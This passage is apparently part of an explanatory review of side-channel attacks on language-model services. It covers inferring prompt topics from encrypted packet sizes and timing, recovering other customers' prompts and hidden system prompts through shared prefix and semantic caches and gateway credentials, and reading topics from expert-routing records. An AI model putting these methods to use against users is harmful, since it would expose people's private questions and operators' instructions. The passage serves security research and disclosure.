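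- DistilBERT is a small language model that other researchers had already trained on ordinary text. McDonald and Bar Or sorted the sizes and delays into 50 ranges each and gave every range its own "word", so that a response became a kind of sentence.

Each classifier's score for a model is the median area under the precision-recall curve across five trials with different random splits of the data. With the best classifier for each model, the score was at least 98 percent for 13 of the 28 models and at least 97 percent for 17. (The paper's text puts 17 models above 98 percent, which doesn't match its table.) Amazon's Nova Lite had the lowest best score, 71 percent.

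These scores come from traffic on real services, but under favorable conditions. Each recording contained one question and one answer, and the researchers knew where it began and ended. The target questions were also more alike than questions on one topic usually are. Dozens were rewordings of "is money laundering illegal?", and the answers probably shared much of their wording. The 20 held-out versions test whether the classifier can handle a new phrasing, but not whether it would recognize a different question on the topic, such as a business owner asking how to report suspicious payments. McDonald and Bar Or note that they have not yet explored a wider set of related questions.

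The background questions may also have made the task easier. A random sample of Quora questions is likely to contain few about tax evasion, fraud or banking rules, the subjects most likely to produce answers similar to those on the target topic. An attacker monitoring real traffic would encounter many such conversations.

### What packet sizes and timing each contribute

Packet sizes were usually much more informative than timing. For the LSTM, the median score across the 28 models was about 97 percent with sizes alone, 71 percent with timing alone and 95 percent with both. This fits the earlier finding that sizes identify medical questions much better than timing does. Adding timing can make a classifier slightly worse because it doubles the number of inputs, some of which are mostly noise.

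However, the pattern varies between services. The table below gives the best of the three classifiers' scores for seven of them. The last column is the researchers' estimate of how many tokens the service put into each packet.

| Model and provider | Sizes only | Timing only | Both | Tokens per packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Turbo (Alibaba) | 98.9% | 71.9% | 99.0% | 4.4 |
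| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.5% | 55.3 |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% | 2.2 |

For Claude 3 Haiku, sizes and timing were about equally informative. Using both raised the score by 11 percentage points, so they must have contained partly different information. GPT-4o mini was easier to attack through OpenAI than through Microsoft, which suggests that the leak depends on how a company serves a model as well as on the model itself.

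Sending several tokens per packet didn't reliably prevent the attack. It scored 99 percent against Alibaba's Qwen models, which put more than four tokens into each packet, and 77.5 percent against Amazon's Nova Pro, which sent about one at a time. McDonald and Bar Or suggest that differences in architecture may explain why some models are more resistant, but they didn't test this.

The researchers also tested how the amount of training data and the temperature affected the scores, using GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers. The scores rose as they added training data, up to 121,111 conversations, and the DistilBERT classifier gained the most. Changing the temperature had no statistically significant effect, whereas in the test with 50 medical questions, a higher temperature cut accuracy by more than two thirds. Random variation in wording can hide which question somebody asked, but it may leave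 enough of the shared vocabulary and layout to reveal the topic.

### Finding one conversation among 10,000

In the experiment, nearly half of the recordings concerned the target topic, far more than in real traffic. The projection to 10,000 unrelated conversations per target is meant to correct for this.

Suppose a network carries 100 conversations about money laundering and one million others. A classifier with 90 percent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would flag 90 of the money-laundering conversations and 1,000 of the others, so only about 8 percent of the conversations it flagged would be about money laundering.

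The attacker can increase the share of alarms that are correct by accepting lower recall. A classifier normally scores each conversation, and the attacker sets the score needed to raise an alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more targets. If it reduces recall to 10 percent and the false-positive rate to 0.001 percent, the attacker gets 10 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so half are correct.

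| Recall | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.00002% | 20 | 0.2 on average | 99% |

The last row corresponds to one false alarm per five million unrelated conversations. An attacker would need a classifier with a false alarm rate about that low to find 20 percent of the targets with almost no mistakes.

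According to the projection, classifiers achieved 100 percent precision for 17 of the 28 models while finding 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations. If 100 people asked about money laundering, the attacker would identify 5 to 20 of them and wrongly accuse nobody. Because the attack misses most of the conversations it looks for, it can't show that a person has avoided a topic. But it could still be useful to a government that only needs to find some of the people discussing a banned subject.

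Microsoft's announcement of the attack gives a higher range of 5 to 50 percent. In the projection, precision did stay at 100 percent for eight models even when the classifier found half of the targets. For other models, precision was very low at the same ratio. The classifier for Claude 3 Haiku scored 91 percent on the original test, but its projected precision was 1.2 percent at 20 percent recall. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, it was 0.2 percent.

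### How far the test data support the projection

A projected precision of 100 percent means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test at that level of recall. This result is more informative if the test included many unrelated conversations. The paper doesn't give that number, but its results allow an estimate. For four models, precision fell from 100 to 10.5 percent as recall rose from 20 to 50 percent. With 10,000 unrelated conversations per target, 10.5 percent precision at 50 percent recall implies a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,350. A fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions is 2,343, so the figures are consistent with one false alarm in a test set of that size.

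A classifier that guesses at random has an expected area under the precision-recall curve equal to the share of targets in the test set. The 20 held-out questions, with 100 recordings each, provide 2,000 targets. If the rest of the test set is the 2,343 unrelated conversations, targets would make up 46 percent of it. The weakest timing-only classifiers scored just over 46 percent, which is consistent with this estimate.

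With so few unrelated conversations, a single false alarm sharply lowers the projected precision. At 50 percent recall, one false alarm would reduce precision from 100 percent to 10.5 percent. At 20 percent recall, it would reduce precision to about 4.5 percent.

A standard rule of thumb helps to quantify the uncertainty. If a classifier makes no mistakes on $n$ independent examples, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95 percent confidence). For 2,343 examples, that is 0.13 percent. At 20 percent recall and 10,000 unrelated conversations per target, the precision could then be as low as

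$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 10{,}000 \times 0.0013} \approx 1.5\%.$$

Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 background questions, that would only guarantee a precision of at least about 7 percent. The true precision may be much higher, and for some models it probably is, but the experiment is too small to distinguish an excellent classifier from one whose alarms are mostly wrong. To confirm the false-positive rate in the last row of the table directly, researchers would need to test around 15 million unrelated conversations without a false alarm.

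McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating and recommend a conservative reading. They see the consistency across models as evidence of a real risk. That consistency does support the claim that the leak is widespread, but it is weaker evidence about rare false alarms, because all the tests drew their background questions from the same Quora collection. If that collection lacks the kinds of conversation that would confuse the classifier, testing more models on it won't reveal the problem. In its announcement, Microsoft gives a similar warning about the limited test data, but also claims that a government or internet provider "could reliably identify" people who ask about specific sensitive topics, which is more than the test can establish.

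McDonald and Bar Or call their results a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because a determined attacker could collect more training data, observe longer conversations or wait until the same person triggers several alarms. Waiting for several alarms could greatly improve precision. If every user has two conversations and the target users ask about money laundering in both, an attacker could act only after two alarms. With the classifier that has 90 percent recall and a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, and assuming independent errors, the attacker would find 81 of 100 target users and wrongly flag about one of a million other users. Precision would rise from 8 to almost 99 percent.

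However, the errors may not be independent. Someone who studies banking law might regularly ask questions that resemble the target topic and set off repeated false alarms. As McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge, varied real-world traffic and network noise could also make the attack less accurate, so "lower bound" is too strong a description.

All these results predate the defenses that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft deployed between August and October 2025, so the scores for those companies' models apply to older versions of the services.

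### Telling medical and legal topics apart

*NetEcho* used a different test, in which the attacker had to choose among ten related labels. One set of prompts described a patient's symptoms and asked which disease from a list fitted them best. The other concerned types of clause in legal contracts. An LSTM received the estimated number of tokens that arrived together and their average length in characters.

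It identified the correct label in 94 percent of medical conversations and 89 percent of legal ones on DeepSeek's API, which puts one to three tokens into each packet. On GPT-4o's API, which usually sends two tokens at a time, it was right for 73 percent of medical and 81 percent of legal conversations. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. For GPT-4o, the number of tokens per group gave an accuracy of only about 10 or 11 percent, so nearly all the information came from lengths. This again suggests that packet sizes reveal more than timing, at least for a service that sends tokens in regular groups.

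These results go further than Whisper Leak's in one respect, because the labels are more alike than money laundering and rainbows. But the test was closed-world, meaning that every prompt belonged to one of the known labels, and the prompts within each set followed a common format. The figures therefore can't be compared with Whisper Leak's precision at a ratio of 10,000 unrelated conversations to one on the target topic.

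*NetEcho* also examines chatbots that smaller companies build on a large provider's model. The provider may group or pad tokens before sending them to the smaller company, but that company's website often then sends them to the user one by one. In a test of one such chatbot, built on GPT-4o, accuracy was 92 percent for medical topics and 89 percent for legal ones, higher than on the API itself. Of seven common ways to deploy a model, only chatbots hosted by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had full defenses.

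### The 2026 benchmark

These studies differed in their data, labels and assumptions, which made their results difficult to compare. Pouryousef and colleagues published a common benchmark in September 2026 to address this. They ran its ten models on their own server, although the title refers to cloud services. The models were open and had about 3 to 15 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The server sent each piece of text to the client as soon as it was ready, without padding.

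The researchers reduced each recording to 168 statistics, such as the average packet size, the delays between packets and the size of bursts (runs of packets in the same direction). They then trained random forests to make two kinds of prediction about single conversations.

Identifying the model was the easier task. With all 168 statistics, the classifier identified the correct one of ten models 95.7 percent of the time, and it did almost as well with burst statistics alone. It could even distinguish two models that had the same underlying network but different later training. An eavesdropper who knows the model can choose a topic classifier trained on that model's traffic.

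Identifying the type of prompt was harder. The six categories were summarization, code generation, mathematical reasoning, logical reasoning, technical explanation and adversarial requests. Using only the packets of the answer, the classifiers correctly categorized 67.4 percent of prompts that were absent from their training data, compared with 16.7 percent for random guessing. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy as 76.7 percent, but that figure doesn't appear in the detailed results. Summarization was the easiest to recognize, with 80 percent recall. Code generation was the hardest, with 53 percent, and the classifiers most often mistook it for mathematical reasoning. The models tend to answer both with several structured steps.

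Pouryousef and colleagues used only the answers because a classifier could use the length of the prompt as a shortcut. Summarization prompts contained the text to be summarized, so their encrypted requests had a median size of 1,388 bytes, compared with 78 bytes in another category. A classifier given only the requests was right 52 percent of the time, but the patterns it learned from these 60 prompts might not hold for other people's prompts.

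The benchmark supports Whisper Leak's basic claim that encrypted answers contain information about the prompt, even when the wording is new to the classifier. It differs somewhat on how much of that information comes from timing and how much from packet sizes. Timing statistics alone gave 55 percent accuracy, compared with 49 percent for packet sizes alone. Removing sizes from the full set of features reduced accuracy by 8 percentage points, and removing timing reduced it by 7. One possible reason for the difference from Whisper Leak is that the benchmark's categories differ more in the kind of work the model does than in vocabulary. The client and server were also close together, so the delays contained little network noise.

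The benchmark can't confirm Whisper Leak's projected precision because all six categories were equally common and none was a rare target. Its 67.4 percent accuracy, which corresponds to an average false-positive rate of about 6.5 percent per category, would be far too low to detect a rare topic. If a category were as rare as 1 in 10,000, roughly one alarm in a thousand would be correct. A stricter threshold might improve this, but the researchers didn't test one. The 60,000 interactions also included only ten different prompts per category. Repeating a prompt 100 times shows how much its traffic varies but doesn't widen the range of questions tested.

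The benchmark also covers AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Teams of two to five agents, all using the same small model, worked on ten types of task, such as fixing bugs, analyzing contracts or answering clinical questions. The classifier identified the type of task with about 85 percent accuracy from the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With traffic from only one agent, its accuracy was 66.5 percent when the agents communicated directly with one another and 78 percent when a central planner coordinated them.

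Agents send long requests that contain intermediate results, and the sizes of these requests were among the most useful features. Without any size information, accuracy fell to between 54 and 59 percent. It also fell, to 52 percent, when the researchers trained the classifier on teams with one way of communicating and tested it on teams with the other. An attacker would therefore do much better with examples from a system organized like the victim's.

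## How can one customer test guesses about another customer's prompt?

Prefix caching can leak information about other customers' prompts to an attacker who sees only their own traffic, whereas the attacks described so far require access to somebody else's. If a service keeps one cache for all its customers, it answers a prompt faster when another customer has recently sent one with the same beginning, so an attacker can submit a guess, measure the time to first token and learn whether the guess was right.

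### Why a repeated beginning is faster

In the models behind chatbots, a token's key and value vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. In *I Know What You Asked* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of two requests for help installing an operating system that are identical until the last word, "Windows" in one and "Linux" in the other. The vectors for the earlier tokens are the same, so the server can reuse them. If the first tokens differ, the server can't reuse anything, because every later vector depends on the first token.

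Loading stored vectors from memory is much faster than computing them. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an A100 GPU at full capacity needs about 0.045 ms to process one prompt token with a 7-billion-parameter model. Loading the stored vectors for that token takes about 0.00035 ms.

As an invented example, suppose a server processes 10,000 prompt tokens per second, or one every 0.1 ms, and loading a stored prefix takes no time. A shared prefix of 1,000 tokens saves 100 ms, and one of 16 tokens saves 1.6 ms. If response times ordinarily vary by about 20 ms, the attacker can usually recognize the first saving from a single measurement, but the second is too small to detect that way.

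In principle, the attacker could reduce the uncertainty by averaging many measurements. It shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so averaging 625 of them would reduce 20 ms to 0.8 ms, half the time saved by 16 cached tokens. But the attacker's first attempt puts the guess in the cache, so later attempts get a fast response whether or not anybody else has sent the same text.

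### Confirming a guess and extending it

The simplest use of the leak is to check whether another customer has sent a text that the attacker already has. This might be a contract, or a document that supposedly contains a competitor's secret instructions to its chatbot. According to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a cache hit shows only that some customer who shares the cache sent the text, not which one. A hit also reveals only recent activity, because servers delete old entries. According to Song and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic delete them after about five minutes without use.

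To find an unknown text, the attacker starts with a known opening, tries different continuations, keeps the one that produces a hit and repeats the process. This can take far fewer guesses than trying complete texts. If a prompt contains a six-digit code and each digit is a separate token, the attacker would need up to a million guesses to find the whole code at once but at most 60 to find it digit by digit.

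The search works this well only if the server reuses single tokens and the attacker can detect a one-token difference. Some servers store the cache in blocks, often of 16 tokens. If the entire code falls within one block, the attacker gets no hit until all six digits are right, which could take up to a million guesses.

Predictable templates make the search much easier. *CacheSolidarity* gives the example of a customer-support service that places the same text before every question and changes only the customer's name and account number. An attacker who knows the template only has to guess those details. The template also helps the prompt reach the minimum length for caching, which is 1,024 tokens at OpenAI. Sun and colleagues examined 17 publicly known prompts that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor send before the user's own request. Each began with at least 1,559 tokens that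 anyone could reproduce exactly.

### Recovering prompts token by token

Song and colleagues tested this kind of search on a chatbot they had built. They tried to recover its system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator places before each conversation. The chatbot ran on SGLang, an open-source program that serves language models and can reuse a single cached token.

A system prompt is a convenient target because the attacker can make the chatbot cache it again and repeat the measurement. The attacker sends unrelated requests to push old entries, including their own earlier guesses, out of the cache, then asks the chatbot an ordinary question to put the system prompt back. A single measurement detected 88 percent of hits, with a false-positive rate of 10 percent. Combining ten raised detection to 99 percent and lowered the false-positive rate to 0.3 percent.

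The attack chose its guesses using a language model trained on other system prompts. It recovered tokens with 89 percent accuracy and needed an average of 111 queries per token. For the 100 of 200 target prompts on which it did best, it recovered about 12 tokens on average, so the 89 percent figure is not the share of each prompt recovered. The longest recovered text had 81 tokens. The main obstacle was predicting the next token, since the attack gave up on a position after 80 wrong guesses. Real system prompts might be harder to recover, because the targets came from the same synthetic collection as the training data.

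PromptPeek, Wu and colleagues' attack, relies on the order of the answers instead of their timing, so the attacker doesn't have to detect a difference of a fraction of a millisecond. When several requests are waiting, SGLang by default first serves those with the longest beginning already in the cache. The attacker sends several possible continuations together, along with filler requests that keep the queue full. A correct guess matches one more cached token than the other candidates, so SGLang answers it before them.

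Wu and colleagues report average success rates of 95 percent when the attacker has no prior knowledge, 99 percent when the attacker knows the template and wants the user's input, and 98 percent when the attacker knows the input and wants the template. These figures include partial recoveries, which the table below excludes.

| Type of prompt | Prompts tested | Whole prompt recovered, no prior knowledge | Input recovered, template known |
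|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blanks | 180 | 56 (31%) | 170 (94%) |
| Role-playing | 153 | 120 (78%) | 151 (99%) |
| Instructions | 1,000 | 899 (90%) | 997 (99.7%) |

Knowing the template helps most with prompts that have an unusual structure. In one case, the template was a request for a diet and exercise plan based on the user's gender, age, weight and height, and the attacker recovered all four details with 60 guesses. Background knowledge also helps with single tokens. The first part of the word "Frankish" took 4,093 guesses without it and 24 with it.

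These results come from a server with one A100 GPU running Llama2-13B, and the attacker used the same model to generate guesses. New requests gradually push older prompts out of memory, so the attacker has limited time. The attack began to recover less text when there were more than 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second. However, some newer models need less memory per token, and with one of these, Llama3-8B, the attack fully recovered all 153 role-playing prompts.

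Wu and colleagues did not test the attack on a public cloud service. A large service has many machines, so a guess may never reach the one that holds the victim's cache. The attacker also normally can't choose whose prompt to recover.

*InputSnatch* (2024) describes a timing attack on a medical question-answering service with a fixed template. The attack recovered the exact name of the disease in 62 percent of cases but the exact description of the symptoms in only 13.5 percent. Symptoms were probably harder to recover because patients can describe them in many ways, whereas an attacker can work through a list of diseases. Song and colleagues note that the attacker must know the template and has no way to remove their own guesses from the cache.

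### Caches that match meaning

Some applications also use a semantic cache, which stores complete answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. For example, a user who asks the chatbot to recommend a comedy movie may receive the answer written for an earlier user who asked for comedy movie suggestions. The cache typically represents each question as a vector and compares it with the vectors of earlier questions. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the application returns the stored answer without running the language model.

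A semantic cache makes guessing easier because the attacker doesn't need the victim's exact words, so a single hit can reveal what somebody asked about. The time difference is also much larger, because a stored answer arrives within milliseconds and a new one can take several seconds. On a hit, the attacker may even receive the answer that the model wrote for the victim.

Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could link a named person to a medical condition. They used GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. In each round, the simulated victim sent five requests. One concerned the target person and condition, such as Alice and heart disease. Another named Alice with a different condition, a third named someone else with heart disease, and the other two were unrelated. The wording of the target request varied.

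The attack detected 81.4 percent of the target requests with one guess and 95.4 percent with five different wordings. With five wordings, the average false-positive rate was 5.6 percent. That average is low partly because half of the non-target requests were unrelated and almost never caused a false positive. When a request named the right person but a different condition, the false-positive rate was 15.2 percent.

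This error matters most to someone trying to learn about Alice's health. Suppose 100 requests mention Alice and a medical condition, and five of them concern heart disease. At the measured rates, the attacker would get about five correct alarms and 14 false ones.

*InputSnatch* also examined legal services that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The attack recovered the meaning of the input to these services in 43 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the setting. Song and colleagues found from company documentation that Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Bedrock and Alibaba offered semantic caching in August 2024, but they did not test whether different customers shared a cache.

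### Which commercial services shared their caches

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial providers shared prefix caches between customers. In September and October 2024, they audited 17 providers using accounts they controlled.

The researchers collected two sets of response times for each service, one for cache misses and one for cache hits. To produce a miss, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else was likely to have sent. To produce a hit, they sent such a prompt from one account, then sent another with the same first 95 percent from a second account. They asked for only one token of output, so the total response time equaled the time to first token. If the service didn't share a cache between the two accounts, both sets of times should have the same distribution.

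They compared the sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_t \left[F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)\right].$$

Here $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ is the share of times in the first set that are no longer than $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ is the same share for the second set. If 70 percent of the attempted hits but only 10 percent of the misses take less than 300 ms, $D$ is at least 0.6. With $n$ times in each set, the probability of getting a gap of at least $D$ by chance is roughly

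$$p \approx e^{-nD^2}.$$

Gu and colleagues used 250 timings per set and required $p$ to be below $10^{-8}$, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.27. They lowered the threshold further when they ran several tests on the same service. With a threshold this low, chance alone is very unlikely to have produced any of the positive results.

Tests detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this was an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for uses such as search. For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within a customer's organization, as their documentation stated.

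Showing that a service shares its cache is easier than deciding whether a single response was a cache hit. For single responses, the average precision was mostly around 0.8, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. An attacker could recognize some hits with almost no false alarms but would miss others. At most services, the audit detected caching after the victim had sent the prompt only once. For the OpenAI and Azure embedding models, the victim had to send it 25 times, possibly because these companies spread requests over several servers with separate caches.

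Gu and colleagues informed the affected providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. Some stopped sharing caches between organizations, and some updated their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper appeared. According to *CacheSolidarity*, Anthropic has since narrowed its caches from the whole organization to a single workspace.

A negative result in the audit doesn't prove that a service had no cache. DeepSeek reported cached tokens in its responses, but Gu and colleagues found no measurable timing difference. Song and colleagues did find one at DeepSeek with documents of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. They built an application that summarized documents for different users through a single DeepSeek account, so the users shared a cache. A simulated attacker with a list of 200 documents could tell with 89 percent accuracy, and a false-positive rate of 5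 percent, whether the victim had uploaded a given one. The attacker needed a copy of each document, but a match could still reveal, for instance, that a law firm was working on a particular merger.

Gu and colleagues also tried to extract prompts token by token but failed because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. A single wrong token ends the search, since nothing after it can match. The researchers didn't rule out such attacks in principle and suggested that known templates might make them easier.

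### When hits and misses can be told apart

*CacheSolidarity* measured how the strength of the leak depends on conditions, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers compared the distributions of response times for hits and misses by calculating how much they overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\left(f_{\text{hit}}(t), f_{\text{miss}}(t)\right)\,dt.$$

$f_{\text{hit}}$ and $f_{\text{miss}}$ are the probability densities of response times for hits and misses. An overlap of 0 means that one measurement always separates a hit from a miss, and an overlap of 1 means that timing gives no information. If hits and misses are equally common, the best possible accuracy from one measurement is $1 - \text{overlap}/2$.

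Suppose response times in the invented example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 ms. A saving of 100 ms gives an overlap of about 0.01, so the attacker would be right more than 99 percent of the time. A saving of 1.6 ms gives an overlap of about 0.97, and the attacker would be right less than 52 percent of the time.

Four conditions affected the overlap in the real measurements:

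- **Prefix length:** Longer shared prefixes made hits easier to recognize, because the server skipped more work. Gu and colleagues likewise found that accuracy fell toward random guessing as prompts became much shorter than 1,000 tokens.
- **Model size:** Larger models take longer to process each token, so a hit saves more time. For the smallest model, the difference was negligible even with long prefixes.
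- **Load:** As the number of requests per second rose, waiting times came to dominate and the difference between hits and misses almost disappeared.
- **Hardware:** Faster GPUs complete the extra work of a miss sooner, which explains why the gap was smaller on an H100 than on an A100.

The result for model size seems to conflict with the audit, in which Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and accuracy on Fireworks. A commercial provider may run its larger models on more or faster GPUs, which could cancel out the effect of size. An outsider usually doesn't know the hardware or the load, so they can't predict from the model's size alone how well an attack will work.

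*CacheSolidarity* also estimated how often prompts contain information worth stealing. An automatic tool found personal information in 19 to 27 percent of prompts in three collections of conversations, and in 76 percent of prompts in another collection, used to train models to follow instructions. A small language model then correctly guessed hidden personal information in up to 52.5 percent of the prompts that contained any. These figures probably overstate the risk. The tool counts any name, place or date, and the paper's examples include Barack Obama's visit to Berlin. One of the collections, UltraChat, consists of conversations between two chatbots. The guessing test measured only how well a model can guess and didn't involve a cache.

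### Gateways that pool their customers

Many developers use models through a gateway, a company or program that offers many models through one account and forwards each request to a provider. The gateway often sends these requests under its own credentials, so the provider treats everyone who uses the gateway as one customer. Those users then share any cache that the provider reserves for that customer.

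Fahey tested this in November and December 2025 with OpenRouter, a large gateway. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks did not share a cache between two accounts that contacted them directly, but all three did to some extent when the accounts used OpenRouter's default credentials. The sharing stopped when each customer supplied their own credentials for the provider, so the common credentials caused it, not the forwarding itself.

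Only the Fireworks result relied on timing. With a shared prefix of 3,891 tokens, the average time to first token was 386 ms for attempted hits and 428 ms for misses. Groq's response times showed no significant difference between accounts, but its responses included the number of prompt tokens that had come from the cache. Providers report this number because they charge less for cached tokens. An attacker can use it to detect a cache hit without timing the response. It revealed sharing every time at Groq and in 4.8 percent of requests at OpenAI. Fahey notified OpenRouter, which acknowledged the report and asked to see the code but didn't reply after receiving access.

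In 2026, Sun and colleagues used the reported number of cached tokens to investigate the cause in more detail. Their basic test has four steps. The table shows the results with OpenAI when two customers share a gateway's credentials and when each has separate credentials.

| Request | Cached tokens, shared credentials | Cached tokens, separate credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Customer A sends a new prompt | 0 | 0 |
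| Customer B sends the same prompt | 1,408 | 0 |
| Customer A repeats it | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Customer B sends an unrelated prompt | 0 | 0 |

The second request shows whether B can read A's cache. The third confirms that the provider cached the prompt, since otherwise a zero for B wouldn't show that B can't read A's cache. The fourth checks that the provider doesn't report cached tokens for every request.

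Five open-source gateways shared caches between customers whose requests used the same credentials, with both OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer separate credentials by default. Providers also limit how far a gateway can separate its customers. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organization, so if a gateway has one organization and more than 100 customers, some of them must share a workspace.

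Some gateways rotate among several credentials. In a test with two credentials, two customers shared a cache in all three trials where the gateway happened to choose the same credential for both, and in none of the three where it chose different ones. Such rotation might explain why Fahey saw only occasional sharing at OpenAI. Rotation doesn't protect customers, because a gateway that picks a new credential for each request gradually spreads one customer's prompts over several shared caches.

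Sun and colleagues looked at 28 widely used models on OpenRouter from companies that don't publish their weights. They found sharing between accounts for 12 models and no sharing for one. Tests of 11 others were inconclusive, and four were not tested. The 12 models accounted for 33.7 percent of the tokens processed by the 28, or 7.1 percent of OpenRouter's total. An attacker could not necessarily read all of that traffic, because each result comes from one pair of accounts and a model may be available through several routes.

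### Reading unknown text through a gateway

Sun and colleagues also went beyond confirming a known prompt and recovered unknown text, though on a very small scale. They planted a sequence of eight words in one account's prompt and tried to recover it from another account, using a commercial service that reported the exact number of cached tokens. The attacker knew that each word was one of four, which left 65,536 possible sequences. The attack identified all eight words correctly.

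The attacker's guesses were again a problem because each one left a new entry in the cache. Sun and colleagues therefore sent the same guesses after a second, similar text that the victim had never used, and compared the two counts. Only the correct word produced a higher count than in this control. When they repeated the procedure without the victim's prompt, the difference disappeared. With these checks, recovering eight words took 258 requests.

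The attack depends on how precisely a service reports the number of cached tokens. Among 11 versions of the Grok model on one gateway, one reported the count to the exact token and two reported it in blocks of 128. In a simulation with 192 unknown words, the attack identified all of them when the count was exact, but only 16 or 17 when it was rounded down to a multiple of eight.

Recovering a prompt also takes more requests when there are more possible words. When Sun and colleagues allowed eight candidates per position, two live attempts stopped early because one of the guesses didn't reach the cached text. With 2,048 candidates, they calculate that recovering eight words with the same checks would take 98,370 requests, all of which would have to be made while the victim's prompt was still in the cache.

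## How are activated experts mapped to the topic of a prompt?

An attacker who knows how much work each expert did can use profiling, as eavesdroppers do with network traffic. Unlike the attacks on prefix caching, this doesn't require guessing the prompt's wording. The attacker runs labeled prompts through the model the victim uses, records which experts process their tokens, trains a classifier on the records and applies it to the record of an unknown prompt. Before the classifier can use a record, the attacker has to turn it into a vector, a list of numbers with the same length for every prompt.

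In most tests of this method, researchers recorded the activations directly from the model's software instead of estimating them from the hardware.

### Turning a record into a vector

The records need converting because prompts differ in length. At each layer, a 20-token prompt produces 20 sets of selected experts and a 300-token prompt produces 300, but most classifiers need inputs of a fixed size. The simplest solution is to count how many tokens each expert received. Ding and colleagues write $S_{i,t} = 1$ if the router sends token $t$ to expert $i$, and $S_{i,t} = 0$ if it doesn't. For a prompt of $N$ tokens, the expert load at one layer is then

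$$L_i = \sum_{t=1}^{N} S_{i,t}.$$

If each of a prompt's $N$ tokens goes to $k$ experts, the loads at a layer add up to $Nk$. DeepSeek-V2 Lite uses 6 of 64 experts per token, so a 50-token prompt produces 300 assignments at each layer, an average of about 4.7 per expert. The attacker joins the loads from all the layers into one vector. Ding and colleagues recorded 26 layers of this model, so their vector has 26 × 64 = 1,664 numbers.

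Counting discards the order of the tokens and which experts processed each one. Hardware measurements during prefill don't reveal this information anyway, because the server runs each expert on all its tokens together. During decode, each step processes one new token, so the sum has only one term and the load is a vector with ones for the $k$ experts selected for that token and zeros everywhere else.

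A full routing trace records which experts were selected for each token, including those in the prompt. Someone with the trace can add up the prompt's selections to find its topic. Nuriyev and Kulp could recover most of a text's words from the separate selections for each token, which reveals far more than the topic.

Raw counts have the disadvantage that a longer prompt increases all of them, so two prompts on the same topic can look different just because of their length. Dividing each count by the layer's total removes this effect. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, calls the result a routing signature:

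$$s_{\ell,e}(x) = \frac{A_{\ell,e}(x)}{\sum_{e'} A_{\ell,e'}(x)}.$$

Here $A_{\ell,e}(x)$ is the number of times prompt $x$ activates expert $e$ at layer $\ell$, and the sum covers all experts at that layer.

If a log contains the router's probabilities as well as its selections, the attacker can average those instead. Tan and colleagues did this in their attack on training data:

$$r_{\ell,e}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{\ell,t,e}.$$

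$T$ is the number of tokens and $p_{\ell,t,e}$ is the probability the router gave to expert $e$ for token $t$. Unlike counts, these averages preserve information such as how close an expert came to being selected.

### A worked example with four experts

Suppose a model has one layer with four experts and sends each token to one of them. An attacker runs many ten-token prompts about cardiology and many about contract law through the model and averages the loads for each topic. They then obtain the loads of an unknown ten-token prompt. (All these numbers are invented.)

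| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for cardiology | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average for contract law | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Unknown prompt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

One simple classifier chooses the topic whose average is closest to the unknown record. To measure closeness, it subtracts the average from the record for each expert, squares the differences and adds them up:

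$$\text{distance to cardiology} = (4-5)^2 + (3-2)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-1)^2 = 2,$$

$$\text{distance to contract law} = (4-1)^2 + (3-2)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-5)^2 = 26.$$

The record is much closer to the cardiology average, so the classifier labels the prompt as cardiology.

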